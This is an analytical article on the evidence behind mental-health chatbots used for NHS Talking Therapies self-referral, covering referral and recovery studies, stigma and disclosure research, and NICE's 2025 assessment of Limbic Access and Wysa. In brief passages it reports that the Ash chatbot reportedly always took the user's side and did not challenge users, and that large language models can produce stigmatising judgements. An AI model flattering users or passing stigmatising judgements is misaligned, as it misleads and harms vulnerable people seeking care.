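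A step is a crude measure of severity, though, because two people on the same step can have very different scores. Clinicians also choose the step after reading the chatbot's report, so it is partly a result of the process under study. The researchers had no individual data on age, gender or ethnicity for patients from other routes, and acknowledge they could not rule out differences in motivation.

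### Changes of treatment

Talking Therapies services offer treatment at different intensities, and patients can be "stepped up" or "stepped down" between them. Suppose a clinician misses Dana's social anxiety and starts her on guided self-help for depression. After several sessions she is no better and moves up to the individual therapy she needed, which a clinician with fuller information might have offered from the start.

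A change of treatment level is therefore the study's closest measure of misdirected referral. Among people who had finished treatment, 5.8% of chatbot users had changed level, compared with 10.5% of the others.

Early information may explain some of the 4.7-point gap between the routes, but probably not all of it. Within the chatbot group, the rate of change was almost the same whether or not people had answered all the clinical questions (p = 0.86). Rollwage and colleagues point out that only 153 people without full answers had finished treatment, too few for a precise comparison, and that the questions in this version were fairly generic. By a rough calculation, the true difference between people with and without full answers could still be about four percentage points in either direction.

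Timing could also have produced part of the gap. Patients who move from self-help to a longer therapy take more time to finish than those who get better on self-help. The study covered only ten months, and its figures imply that about 28% of chatbot users had finished treatment by the end, against 33% of the others. If chatbot users had joined later on average, more of their stepped-up cases would still have been in treatment and missing from the count. The lower share could have other causes, such as fewer chatbot users needing treatment. Following everyone for a year after referral would show whether timing contributed to the gap.

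The rate of treatment changes is an imperfect guide to misdirection, even when measured accurately. Moving someone up after a lighter treatment fails can be good care, and a service that never reviewed its patients would have a rate of zero. Dana would count as a drop-out if she gave up on self-help after three sessions, but as correctly placed if she finished it without improving and nobody moved her up. So would a patient who got the wrong therapy at the right intensity.

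The most serious omission from the rate of treatment changes is people who never became patients, because the chatbot turned them away or they abandoned the conversation. Someone who needed a specialist team but received no care could not change treatment level, so the rate could be low even if many of these people went without help. NICE's committee noted a lack of evidence on what happens to people who can't get into the service or are referred elsewhere.

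### Recovery

"Reliable recovery" means a patient's symptoms have fallen by more than measurement error would explain and ended below the clinical threshold. Rollwage and colleagues required a drop of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. By this standard, 58% of chatbot users who finished treatment recovered, compared with 27.4% of patients from other routes.

Better information could help some people recover, by getting them the right treatment sooner or leaving more time to talk during the assessment. It is unlikely to double the recovery rate, and the study's figures show that it didn't. Chatbot users who skipped clinical questions gave their clinicians little or no extra information, yet 46.9% of them recovered, 19.5 points above the rate for other routes. That difference is nearly two-thirds of the whole gap and must have another explanation, most likely differences between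 the patients or in how the services recorded them.

The 27.4% is itself strangely low, since reliable recovery at Talking Therapies services without the chatbot was 47% to 48% in the company's other study, discussed below. The rate for both Everyturn groups combined is about 36%, so either Everyturn's services were doing unusually badly or something is wrong with the comparison. Rollwage and colleagues don't comment on how low the 27.4% is.

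Differences between the nine services could also widen the gap. If the services with the most chatbot users also had the best therapists, chatbot users would recover more often even if the tool did nothing. The paper lists no adjustment for which service a patient attended.

The remaining gap in recovery rates is the 11.8 points between chatbot users who answered all the clinical questions and those who didn't. Of the 153 without full answers who finished treatment, about 72 recovered. At the other group's rate, 90 would have recovered, a difference of only 18 people (p = 0.02).

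The two groups were similar in age, gender, ethnicity, disability, previous treatment and severity, but people who skip the questions may differ in other ways. For example, someone too overwhelmed to finish them may also find therapy harder. When 32 former patients tested the chatbot, 12 found the questions long and potentially overwhelming, and 8 found them emotionally difficult.

### Recovery across 18 services

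Comparing recovery at whole services before and after they introduced the chatbot is a better check. *Conversational AI facilitates mental health assessments and is associated with improved recovery* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, a 2022 preprint later published in *BMJ Innovations*) examined 18 services run by four providers. It compared the three months up to launch with the period starting four months after launch, because patients finish treatment 119 days after referral on average.

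Reliable recovery rose from 47.1% to 48.9% at the services with the chatbot and fell from 48.3% to 46.9% at the others over the same period, so a general trend can't easily explain the difference. The researchers also compared the chatbot services with only the half of the other services that were most similar to them in earlier recovery rates and changes in patient numbers. The chatbot services still improved by 3.1 percentage points relative to that group.

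The 3.1-point gain is far less than the patient-level study would predict. At Everyturn, about three in ten people who finished treatment had come through the chatbot. If it had raised their chance of recovery by 30.6 points, recovery across a whole service should have risen by about 9 points. A 3.1-point gain implies roughly 10 points per chatbot user, assuming a similar share of users and no benefit to anyone else. Even that would be a surprisingly large effect for an intake tool, since the preprint estimates that giving every patient an extra therapy session would raise recovery by 5.1 points.

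In their 2023 paper, Rollwage and colleagues argue that selection is highly unlikely to explain the improvement, because it appeared across whole services. They reason that a service's overall recovery rate wouldn't change if the chatbot merely attracted patients who would have recovered anyway. This holds only if the same people would have come without the chatbot, and Habicht and colleagues' study suggests that the chatbot brings in new people. If those people are less ill or more motivated than other patients, the service's recovery rate will rise without anyone getting better care.

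As in the referral study, the statistical tests treat patients as independent. But only four providers decided to adopt the chatbot, and a new training programme at one of them could affect several services at once.

Everyone who wrote the preprint worked for Limbic as an employee or a paid consultant. On the patient-level paper, Rollwage and colleagues declare that six of the eight authors were employees with shares, a seventh was a paid consultant with shares, and the eighth worked for Everyturn. These ties are a reason to want an outside check. Only the service-level study allows one, because it used public statistics and the team released its code, while the patient data are confidential.

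### Later evidence

In the newest follow-up, Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 practitioners at nine services between April 2024 and April 2025. The practitioners rated their recent assessments with and without a report from the chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the ease of assessment tasks at 4.6 with the report and 4.0 without it. Most of the difference came from feeling prepared and finishing on time, and less from tasks such as identifying a diagnosis or choosing a treatment. They also reported feeling better about assessments with the report and finding them less mentally demanding.

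The survey supports the idea that clinicians arrive prepared and need less time, but it is weaker evidence that they choose better treatments. It did not objectively measure accuracy, duration or patient outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that patients with a report may simply have been easier to assess.

NICE's full 2026 assessment still relied on the Everyturn study alone for the 12.7-minute figure and found no relevant evidence on quality and accuracy. The ongoing studies its assessors listed include a randomized controlled trial sponsored by Limbic, which had given them preliminary data on 5,030 people. Random assignment would address the differences in motivation and illness that the earlier studies could not remove, provided the trial also follows people who drop out before their assessment.

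## Stigma: surveys of people who would rather not tell a human

The Limbic studies counted referrals, appointments and recoveries, but none measured stigma. Supporters rely mostly on surveys and laboratory experiments for evidence that people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a person. Few of these involve a chatbot that refers people to a health service.

### Four things called stigma

Public stigma is what other people believe about mental illness. Dana's manager may think, for example, that depressed people are unreliable. Self-stigma is applying such beliefs to oneself, as when Dana thinks she is weak for not coping. Either can lead to label avoidance, whether Dana fears a label in her medical record or in other people's minds. Fear of being judged in conversation is narrower. Dana might accept a diagnosis in her file and still dread the GP's reaction when she explains that she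 hides in the toilets before meetings.

A chatbot could plausibly reduce that last fear, because nobody is watching while Dana types. But *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) reports that some people feel judged by conversational programs too. Label avoidance is harder to deal with. An anonymous chatbot leaves no label, but a self-referral chatbot has to ask for Dana's name, and its report goes into the service's records. Self-stigma doesn't depend on being watched, so privacy may not reduce it much. Using the chatbot also won't change her manager's mind.

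Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, argue that enthusiasts often confuse avoiding stigma with reducing it. If Dana tells a chatbot something she has told nobody else, she has avoided stigma on that occasion, which Chen and colleagues call "stigma buffering". Stigma has fallen only if she now expects less judgement from people or thinks less badly of herself, or if the people around her have changed their views. She could refer herself by chatbot three times in ten years and still be as frightened of her GP as she was at the start.

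Some chatbots do seem to reduce stigma. Chen and colleagues cite a small group of studies in which users became less inclined to blame, fear or avoid people with mental illness. Designers built those chatbots to reduce stigma, using guided social contact, education and perspective-taking exercises, none of which an intake questionnaire includes. Large language models can even worsen stigma, as researchers have found them producing negative judgements about people with borderline personality disorder or addictions.

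For a health service, it may be enough that a chatbot helps people seek care despite stigma. If it gets someone to an assessment, they can have treatment whether or not their opinion of themselves has improved.

### Tabatha and the people who avoid labels

The most direct evidence on label avoidance comes from *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* (Kosyluk, Baeder and colleagues, 2024), an online survey of American adults in May and June 2021. The researchers recruited 640 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and kept 329. They excluded 160 people for finishing in under ten minutes, 80 for failing an attention check (such as spelling "horse" backwards) and 71 for answering more than once.

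After a long set of questionnaires, participants could stop or try a prototype chatbot called Tabatha, and they received $5 either way. Tabatha was a scripted program that asked what name the person wanted to use, listed emergency numbers, went through the PHQ-9 and explained the score. People who scored up to 14 got links to information and self-help, and those who scored higher got a crisis text line or helpline. Tabatha could not book an appointment or refer anyone to a therapist.

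Of the 329 participants, 222 (67%) agreed to try the chatbot and 168 completed the PHQ-9, which is 76% of those who agreed and about half of all participants. People who declined mostly felt they didn't need mental health services (40), had no interest in chatbots (36) or preferred to talk to a human (33).

Of the 83 people who said they were currently distressed, 73 (88%) agreed to use the chatbot, compared with 61% of those who were not. Among the distressed, label avoidance was the only measure that predicted who would agree. Each extra point on the label-avoidance scale, which runs from 10 to 50, multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.29). By the paper's model, a distressed person's chance of agreeing was roughly 73% with a score of 20 and 91% with a score of 30.

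This is an encouraging direction, since one would expect people who avoid labels to avoid anything to do with mental health. But only 10 distressed people declined, so a few different answers could have erased the result. The researchers also had about a dozen scales that might have predicted use, and with that many candidates one will quite often look significant by luck. (The paper gives the model's p-value as below 0.01, but its chi-squared value of 4.16 corresponds to about 0.04.)

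Oddly, people in the full sample with favourable attitudes to treatment and people with pessimistic attitudes were both more likely to try Tabatha. Discomfort with technology was also associated with greater use. Perhaps some participants tended to agree to whatever they were presented with, including the chatbot.

Another problem is that Kosyluk and colleagues measured label avoidance with the Self-Stigma of Seeking Help scale, which measures how asking for help would affect a person's opinion of themselves. Someone can score high on it without caring who else finds out. The finding may therefore be about shame rather than label avoidance, and the two need different remedies.

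The paper concludes that people high in label avoidance probably won't go to a clinic but probably will use a chatbot. The survey tested only whether they would use a chatbot, since it didn't offer anyone a clinic appointment. Many of the people keenest to try Tabatha were already in treatment, so stigma had not kept them out of care. Among people in treatment, 82% agreed to try it, compared with 61% of those who weren't.

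Tabatha's users were anonymous until it asked for a mobile number, and their response to that request is more telling for self-referral. The number was needed to send one follow-up message two weeks later, and only 63 of the 222 users agreed to give one. The most common objection was that contact information is private, and 20 people did not want to give their number to a robot. Of the 56 people who received the message, 9 opened the link and 5 had used the resources. These were survey workers with little reason to want a follow-up, so people looking for therapy would surely be more willing. Still, a self-referral chatbot has to ask for the contact details that most of Tabatha's users withheld.

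### Who finds Ash helpful

*Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports the second survey, of people who had already chosen a chatbot. They used Ash, made by Slingshot AI, which offers emotional support itself and does not refer people to a service. Two of the paper's four authors work at Slingshot. The researchers invited users by email between September 2024 and January 2026. Of the 1,261 people who completed the survey, they analysed the 395 who had written something about barriers to therapy.

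Two coders read these answers and marked whether each person mentioned shame or stigma (19% did), trouble getting access (17%) or cost (24%). Participants also rated how much they believed Ash could help their mental health, averaging 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were 0.45 points higher among people who mentioned shame or stigma than among those who didn't, and 0.31 points higher among people who mentioned access problems. Mentioning cost made no clear difference, perhaps because Ash was free. The result for shame or stigma hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how important each person considered improving their mental health.

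Almost all of the shame effect came from people who had already been in therapy. Among them, those who mentioned shame rated Ash 0.62 points higher than those who did not. Among people who had never seen a professional, the difference was 0.03, although that group was too small to rule out an effect of nearly half a point. If stigma keeps people out of care and chatbots remove that barrier, the effect should be largest among people who have never had care.

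The wording of the survey may explain part of this. People who had never had therapy had to say why, while those who had were only invited to share other thoughts about mental health professionals. Someone who responded by describing feeling judged by a therapist would count as having a shame barrier, and would naturally prefer Ash. This overlap between shame and bad experiences of therapy also weakens the finding that shame predicted rating Ash above past therapy.

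Users who mentioned shame had a better opinion of Ash than others did, but they didn't use it more. They had about 20% fewer sessions, a difference that could be due to chance. Users with access problems had 64% more sessions than others, and those with cost problems had 70% more. Company records show no sessions for about a fifth of the 395 people, either because they never used Ash or because their email addresses didn't match.

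Other surveys also suggest that some people use chatbots because they would rather not tell a human. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, users of another chatbot, Clare, said their main reasons for using it included avoiding face-to-face contact and managing embarrassment. In *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, patients with social anxiety valued that nobody could see them using an AI assistant, and one had not told friends about it. This privacy helps people cope with public stigma but does not reduce it.

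Most people don't seem to prefer chatbots to humans for discussing their mental health. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, 47% of 500 participants were comfortable sharing mental health information with a chatbot, while only about a quarter were uncomfortable sharing it with a professional. These totals don't show how many people would tell a chatbot but not a professional, the group that matters most for access.

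### Do people tell a machine more?

Surveys record what people say they would do. Experiments can compare what they disclose, and the results go in several directions.

An influential 2014 experiment used a virtual human, an animated figure on a screen that conducts a spoken interview. People disclosed more personal details when they believed the figure ran by itself than when they believed someone in another room was operating it, as described in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017).

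Their own study tested 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Each answered three questions about post-traumatic stress on the official military form, on an anonymous computer form and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. Technical failures reduced the analysis to 24 participants, who reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. In a second, larger group of serving and former soldiers, participants also reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on the anonymous form, but the difference only approached statistical significance.

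This study compared the interview with a form, not with a human interviewer. It is relevant to Sin's point about Limbic Access, that a web form doesn't involve a human either, because it suggests people may disclose more in conversation than by ticking boxes. But the soldiers always filled in the anonymous form before the interview, so they had already been thinking about their symptoms, and the interviewer worded the questions slightly differently. Lucas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health problems on an anonymous form as on the official one. Anonymity seems to increase disclosure a great deal even without a chatbot.

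Two experiments with human partners found no advantage for the machine. *Digital Confessions* (2024) compared a human with a chatbot among 286 people, who described their disclosures as equally intimate in both cases. They feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more. Only their sense of anonymity directly affected how intimate their disclosures were.

Ho, Hancock and Miner had every participant talk to a human but told some that their partner was a chatbot, as Ho describes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. This kept the quality of the replies from affecting the comparison. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the 98 participants benefited as much from confiding in a supposed chatbot as in a person.

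The newest of these experiments is the least favourable to chatbots. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by computer and 3.85 with a chatbot. Participants also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot.

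Participants were significantly less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to the doctor in the room, but the gap between the chatbot and the doctor by computer could be chance (p = 0.15). The abstract states more broadly that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. The comparison with the doctor by computer was also weak, because participants who saw messages from "Dr. Johnny Doe" mostly thought they were dealing with a machine, rating that idea 5.12 out of 7, against 5.92 in the chatbot group. Participants also only imagined disclosing, so the embarrassment that a chatbot might relieve was probably mild to begin with.

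How human a chatbot seems can also affect how much people disclose. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a modest effect in the opposite direction from the 2014 experiment.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because people tend to fear a machine's judgement less but also to trust it less. Which matters more probably depends on the stakes and on who will read the answers. The averages may also hide differences between people. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites its researchers' earlier finding that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another study in which socially anxious people felt less anxious with a robot. If a chatbot helps less confident people to speak but makes more confident people say less, the average effect could be zero. None of these experiments was designed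 to recruit the people the argument is about, those whom shame had kept away from care.

### What anonymity meant to twelve patients

*LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* comes closer to covering people who would rather not tell a human. It reports interviews with twelve patients in North West England who had sought help between March 2020 and February 2022, seven of them from Talking Therapies. The patients discussed self-referral by form and by phone rather than chatbots in particular.

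Several participants liked self-referral for its anonymity, although nobody can refer themselves for therapy without giving a name. For one bisexual participant, who was ashamed of feeling so bad, anonymity meant being able to ask for help without facing anyone. For others, it meant that the therapist would know about their sexuality or gender before they met, so they wouldn't have to announce it and watch the reaction. Similarly, one participant liked phone appointments because there was no need to manage someone else's feelings about their appearance.

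Lack of privacy at home was a separate problem. One participant, whose family did not know about their gender, held back during remote appointments for fear that someone would overhear or walk in. Typing to a chatbot would give them more privacy than a phone call.

Other participants disliked referring themselves. Some found it impersonal and wanted to talk to a professional. One felt fobbed off when a GP told them to self-refer. Another worried that without a professional's backing the service might turn them down, or that they were making it all up. One participant felt dreadful because filling in a questionnaire made them see how unwell they were. This may be the same experience that Habicht and colleagues classed as "self-realisation" and counted as positive.

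After referral, staff judged some participants in the way they had feared. One participant asked for a different therapist because sessions no longer felt safe after they disclosed their sexuality. An asexual participant was offered sex therapy instead of help with the problems they had sought help for. A better referral process would not have prevented either experience.

### A first step or a way of staying away

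Critics object that a tool which spares people the discomfort of telling someone may also keep them from getting over it. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that many therapies assume people improve partly by putting up with feeling exposed in front of a therapist. The objection is especially strong in Dana's case, because avoidance helps keep social anxiety going. Each time she escapes a frightening conversation, she loses a chance to learn that it would have been bearable.

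A chatbot might also delay care by making people feel just well enough to stop looking for it. Among Ash users who compared it with past therapy, 67% rated Ash as more helpful. Of 42 critical users, 8 said it did not challenge them, and one complained that it always took the user's side. Young people in workshops that Poulsen and colleagues ran in Australia worried that services might use chatbots to justify offering less human care.

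Supporters reply that, without a chatbot, many of these people would probably tell no one. The young Australians themselves thought a chatbot could offer a "soft entry into care" to people put off by stigma or by the power that professionals hold. Health professionals in *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world*, a study in Latin America, expected patients to be more honest with a chatbot, which could then lead them to formal care. *Clinical Virtual Reality tools to advance the prevention, assessment, and treatment* describes SimCoach, an online character that predates today's chatbots. It let American soldiers and veterans discuss their symptoms anonymously and helped them find a live clinician if they wanted one.

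The reply is much stronger for a self-referral chatbot than for a companion like Ash. Dana's conversation lasts perhaps twenty minutes and leads to an appointment with a clinician, so it could hardly become a substitute for therapy. Ash has no end point, and 32% of the users in the survey had 31 or more sessions. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that tools like Ash could build people's confidence and then steer them towards human care. They cite a six-week pilot in which users reported more social support afterwards, but an open pilot can't show that Ash was the cause.

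Neither side has much evidence on whether ashamed people go on to take the second step. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people before they reach a service's website, since anyone who gets that far has already overcome some of the difficulty. They could find distressed, untreated adults who score high on self-stigma and randomly assign them to one of three invitations to the same therapy service: a chatbot, a web form with the same questions (to isolate the effect of the conversation), or a phone number.

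The main outcome in a trial of a self-referral chatbot should be how many people speak to a clinician within, say, three months, and how soon. This should include people who abandon the chatbot and go to a GP, since they have still found care. The trial should also record whether people repeat to the clinician what they typed, because someone who reports thoughts of suicide to the chatbot may still hide them from a clinician two weeks later.

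Chen and colleagues also want future studies to measure fear of human judgement and lasting changes in attitudes. In this trial, that would mean repeating the self-stigma scale after six months and asking whether people had told a friend or relative. If the chatbot group reached clinicians sooner but felt just as ashamed, the chatbot would have helped people seek care despite stigma without reducing it. The critics would be right if that group reached clinicians later or ended up more afraid of telling people. A third possibility is that more people book an appointment with a human but don't attend, in which case the chatbot would only have moved the obstacle from booking to attending.

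Suppose that 20% of people given the phone number would reach a clinician, compared with 30% of those given the chatbot (invented figures). The trial would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is not a large trial, but recruiting would be hard because the people it needs are the least likely to answer an advertisement about mental health.

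## The 2025 NICE assessment of Limbic Access and Wysa

Health services began using both tools without waiting for such a trial. By early 2025 about 40% of Talking Therapies services used Limbic Access, and its maker had counted more than 350,000 referrals through it. Wysa had counted 186,179 through its Digital Referral Assistant. On 24 July 2025 NICE recommended both tools for a trial period, on terms set out in its *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025).

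### A provisional recommendation

An early value assessment is NICE's procedure for promising technologies that don't yet have much evidence. If a product looks likely to help where the need is great, the NHS can use it for a limited time while its maker collects the missing evidence. NICE then decides whether the NHS should adopt it routinely.

Services can use these two tools for three years, for people aged 16 and over, and pay for them from their ordinary budgets. The companies must arrange funding for the research, confirm every year that it is on track and submit the results at the end. Each tool must also meet the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, NHS England's standards for digital products. If the companies don't keep to these terms, NICE may revise or withdraw the recommendation.

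A group at the University of Liverpool reviewed the evidence, and its report appears in NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025). The group considered only what happens up to the end of the clinician's first assessment, so it excluded recovery rates, changes of treatment level and the accuracy of the diagnoses that Limbic Access suggests. As a result, the committee did not have to weigh doubtful claims about recovery, but it had little basis for judging whether patients got the right treatment.

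The reviewers also looked at two other products, but neither got a recommendation. Censeo Digital was not yet running in any Talking Therapies service, and the company behind AskFirst didn't answer requests for information.

### Two classes of medical device

Both chatbots are medical devices and carry the UKCA mark, which shows that a product meets British requirements. NICE's *Information about the technologies* puts Wysa's tool in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and Limbic Access in Class IIa, the next class up. The class depends largely on what the software is for. A tool that organises patients' answers can stay in Class I, but one that informs decisions about diagnosis, as Limbic Access does by suggesting likely conditions, belongs in Class IIa. Limbic Access is the only one of the four products that Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has audited.

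The audit counts in Limbic's favour, but a higher device class is not evidence that patients benefit. NICE's assessment also excluded the diagnostic suggestions, which are the reason for the higher class. Most of the research on Limbic Access used the earlier Class I version. NICE's reviewers said interim data suggest the new version does at least as well as the old one.

### Ten sources and three company responses

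The committee had ten sources on Limbic Access. Two were the peer-reviewed studies of referrals and assessments by Habicht, Rollwage and their colleagues. The rest included usability tests, staff surveys, user feedback and the company's answers to NICE's questions. Some were very small, including two usability tests with 16 patients each.

The evidence for Wysa was three sets of material from the company, none of which included a published study comparing its chatbot with another route. Wysa said its tool saved clinicians 16 to 21 minutes per assessment, but expert advice was that it saved no time. At one service, 91% of people who had answered all the clinical questions were booked for a 30-minute assessment instead of the usual 60. This doesn't prove that 30 minutes was enough, and the reviewers note that some of these patients may have had longer or additional assessments.

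NICE's committee judged the overall quality of evidence "broadly comparable" for the two tools, because most of it came from the companies or from authors with ties to them, though it acknowledged that only Limbic had peer-reviewed studies. The committee was generous to Wysa. Outsiders can check the referral totals in Limbic's study and dispute its choice of comparison group, but they can do little to check Wysa's unpublished average.

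### Why the committee called the tools low risk

The committee first considered the lack of evidence on people who couldn't get into a service or were sent elsewhere. Clinical experts said that turning people away without a formal clinical assessment goes against the programme's manual. The experts wanted the tools to collect risk information and leave the decision to clinicians. The companies replied that their tools do not automatically exclude anyone.

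The reviewers added that people can still use other routes. Users reported high satisfaction. A healthcare professional still makes the clinical judgement, and one expert said that the companies must manage clinical risk through a national safety process. For these reasons, NICE's committee concluded that the tools were low risk to use while the companies collected more evidence.

One of the committee's specialist members reported that a digital front door had received 3,301 referrals since its launch and directed 664 people elsewhere. That is about 20% if the 3,301 includes those people, or 17% if it doesn't. NICE's reviewers describe the redirection as automatic.

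The companies may have meant that their software rejects nobody on clinical grounds. Wysa's tool does redirect people who are too young or whose GP is outside the area. A 15-year-old probably benefits from being told immediately about a children's service. But even the location rule has exceptions, such as patients registered with an online GP.

Clinical suitability takes more judgement. Someone dependent on alcohol would usually need a specialist service, while someone who has recently started drinking to cope with panic attacks might be suitable for Talking Therapies. A crude question about alcohol could exclude both. Services can customise their eligibility questions, but the reviewers couldn't tell how the services in the studies had done so.

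Human staff also reject referrals before any clinical assessment, so a chatbot may be no worse. However, services normally write to the person and their GP to explain a rejection. The specialist counted writing fewer letters as a saving. If no letter goes out, the GP may never learn that the patient asked for help.

Clinical and patient experts worried that the software might present information selectively and so lead clinicians to the wrong diagnosis. Dana's clinician would still make the decision, but might never ask about social anxiety if her report put depression first and left out what she had typed about dreading meetings.

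Limbic had tested a related problem, whether its software's choice of questionnaire could bias clinicians. It showed 40 clinicians 40 example referrals, with and without the results of additional anxiety questionnaires chosen by the software. The choice was right in 20 cases and wrong in the other 20. The company concluded that the software's suggestions did not appear to bias clinicians.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' summary. They report statistically significant results for the clinicians' choice of main problem in every comparison, including the cases with the wrong questionnaire. If the wrong questionnaire had no influence, accuracy in those cases should not have changed. The influence need not be harmful, since a low score on an irrelevant questionnaire can help rule out a condition. The reviewers report no significant differences when clinicians could name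 two likely diagnoses.

The test also couldn't settle the experts' worry. Clinicians were reading example cases, so they couldn't question a patient, and adding a questionnaire is different from leaving something out. Limbic reports about 93% accuracy for its software, counting a result as correct if the right condition was among its top two suggestions out of eight categories. Always guessing the two most common conditions would also score fairly well. The reviewers considered these results outside the scope of the assessment. The committee relied on the clinician's judgement as a safeguard without having properly assessed how the software affects that judgement.

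Some services offer Wysa's chatbot as the only way to self-refer online, though people can still telephone or go through a GP. At those services, 91.2% of people completed the first set of questions, compared with 69.1% to 72.5% in three case studies where a web form was also available. Some people may leave the chatbot when they have an easy alternative, although the services may also differ in other ways.

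NICE's committee said that people were unlikely to be disadvantaged if services kept several referral methods. It suggested that services do this, but did not make it a formal condition of using the tools. A service could therefore meet the conditions and still make its other referral methods hard to find.

In a 2024 feedback report from Limbic, 94.3% of 17,931 users called the process helpful. The 0.8% who found it unhelpful, about 140 people, said they needed immediate human attention. Their responses matter more for judging safety than those of the thousands who found the chatbot convenient. The figures may also exclude people who gave up before the end.

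"Low risk" seems reasonable for someone who finishes the questions and soon speaks to a careful clinician, but it is much less certain for people the software sends elsewhere. The reviewers found no evidence of harm, but they also found no study designed to measure it.

### What £6 has to buy

Limbic charges between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral, including VAT, and busier services pay less. Wysa charges between £1.39 and £3.90, plus a set-up fee in the first year. NICE gives that fee as £10,180, but the listed price of £9,150 plus 20% VAT is £10,980, which also fits the reviewers' calculations.

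An average Talking Therapies service gets 11,801 referrals a year. NICE's reviewers estimate that between 4,834 and 7,435 of them would come through a chatbot. At the listed prices, the service would pay roughly £32,000 to £45,000 a year for Limbic Access, or £19,000 to £26,000 for Wysa's tool after the first year.

To judge whether a treatment or tool is worth its price, NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health. Two years at half of full health also make one QALY. The reviewers assumed that the NHS would pay up to £20,000 for each QALY gained and calculated how much health a chatbot would need to add if it saved no time:

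0.0003 QALYs × £20,000 = £6

That is close to Limbic's highest fee (the exact figure for £6.59 is 0.00033 QALYs). A gain of 0.0003 QALYs equals about two and a half hours in full health, or a rise in quality of life from 0.6 to 0.7 for a little over a day.

This threshold is an average across all referrals, so it could be met even if most people gained nothing. If one person in a hundred reached the right therapy sooner and so had a quality of life of 0.7 instead of 0.6 for just under four months, that gain would justify the fee for all hundred. But if one person in a thousand lost 0.3 QALYs because the chatbot sent them to the wrong place, that would cancel the whole benefit. The low threshold makes the tool easy to justify if it does slightly more good than harm, but nobody has measured its benefits or its harms.

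The reviewers also worked out how much time a chatbot would have to save to cover its fee. The NHS puts the cost of an assessment at £186, or £3.10 a minute if it lasts an hour. Saving 2.1 minutes would therefore cover Limbic's highest fee. Wysa's tool would have to save 2.7 minutes in the most expensive first-year case. The companies claim to save far more time than this.

Those savings are real only if the service uses the time for something else. The committee's experts said that clinicians would spend it on better conversations, and NICE states that the tools would not lead to more assessment appointments per professional. In that case, the service pays the fee without reducing staff costs, so the fee is justified only if care improves. At the Wysa service that booked 30-minute assessments, the time saved could free clinicians for other work, but patients lose the longer conversation.

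Services also pay for referrals that never lead to an assessment. Saving five minutes per assessment is worth £15.50, enough for about 2.4 referrals at the highest fee of £6.59. The reviewers say it would cover three or four at that fee, but by their own figures it would cover that many only near Limbic's lowest price.

NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025) lists training, promotion and digital safety checks as possible extra costs. The reviewers thought costs beyond the licence would be small, while the committee's clinical experts said safety checks could be expensive. The 2.1-minute threshold excludes these costs.

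### People the chatbots may leave out

People need a suitable device and a reliable internet connection to use a chatbot. Even with both, they may struggle if they read poorly, find screens difficult or are too depressed to finish a long set of questions. Older people are already under-represented in Talking Therapies, making up 5.6% of referrals in 2021/22 against an expected 12%. A chatbot could widen that gap, although it could also help people who have trouble travelling or using the phone.

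The evidence on disability is thin. Limbic says that people with physical disabilities take about 11 minutes to complete a referral, compared with 9 for people without a disability. In one of its usability tests, five people with physical or learning disabilities found the tool generally usable. This is somewhat reassuring about people who can operate a chatbot, but it does not cover people who never start a referral.

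A translated question can be grammatically correct but make little sense in another culture, and the software may misinterpret what someone writes in a second language. One expert complained that the tool they knew was not available in other languages. A service could therefore receive more referrals from ethnic minorities overall, as Habicht and colleagues found, while excluding people who speak little English.

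People experiencing domestic violence or insecure housing may avoid digital services for fear that someone will see their answers. Wysa's tool uses language-processing software and a set of risk-related phrases to search what people type for signs of self-harm or domestic violence, which can help only if they feel safe enough to mention these things. Patients also worried about data breaches, and NICE tells services to have suitable IT systems and rules for handling information.

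The reviewers point out that most of these problems also affect ordinary web forms. These problems are a strong reason to keep a phone line staffed by people, but a weaker reason to prefer a form to a chatbot.

NICE also received 433 responses to a questionnaire for people who had used Talking Therapies. Of the respondents, 82% were at least "somewhat" willing to use digital technology before an assessment. They liked being able to answer in their own time and in their own words. Others found the idea impersonal, worried about confidentiality or wanted someone to explain the questions.

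The sample was 74% women and 79% White British, and 91% spoke English as their first language, so it provides little evidence about the people most likely to have trouble with a chatbot. Most respondents (87%) had not used any of the assessed tools. Only 9% said they had been offered another way to give their information, while 49% said they had not and 42% weren't sure, so many people may not know about other routes even where they exist.

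### The evidence due by 2028

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025) lists what the companies must find out before the committee can recommend routine use. They need to show whether the tools collect good information, improve assessments and treatment decisions, and save staff time overall once the time spent reading the chatbot's report is counted.

NICE prefers randomized trials for comparing treatment effects, but suggests following similar groups of people who do and don't use a chatbot. Another option is a stepped-wedge trial, in which services adopt the tool at different times, usually in random order. This would address one of the main weaknesses of the earlier research, in which services chose whether and when to adopt the tool.

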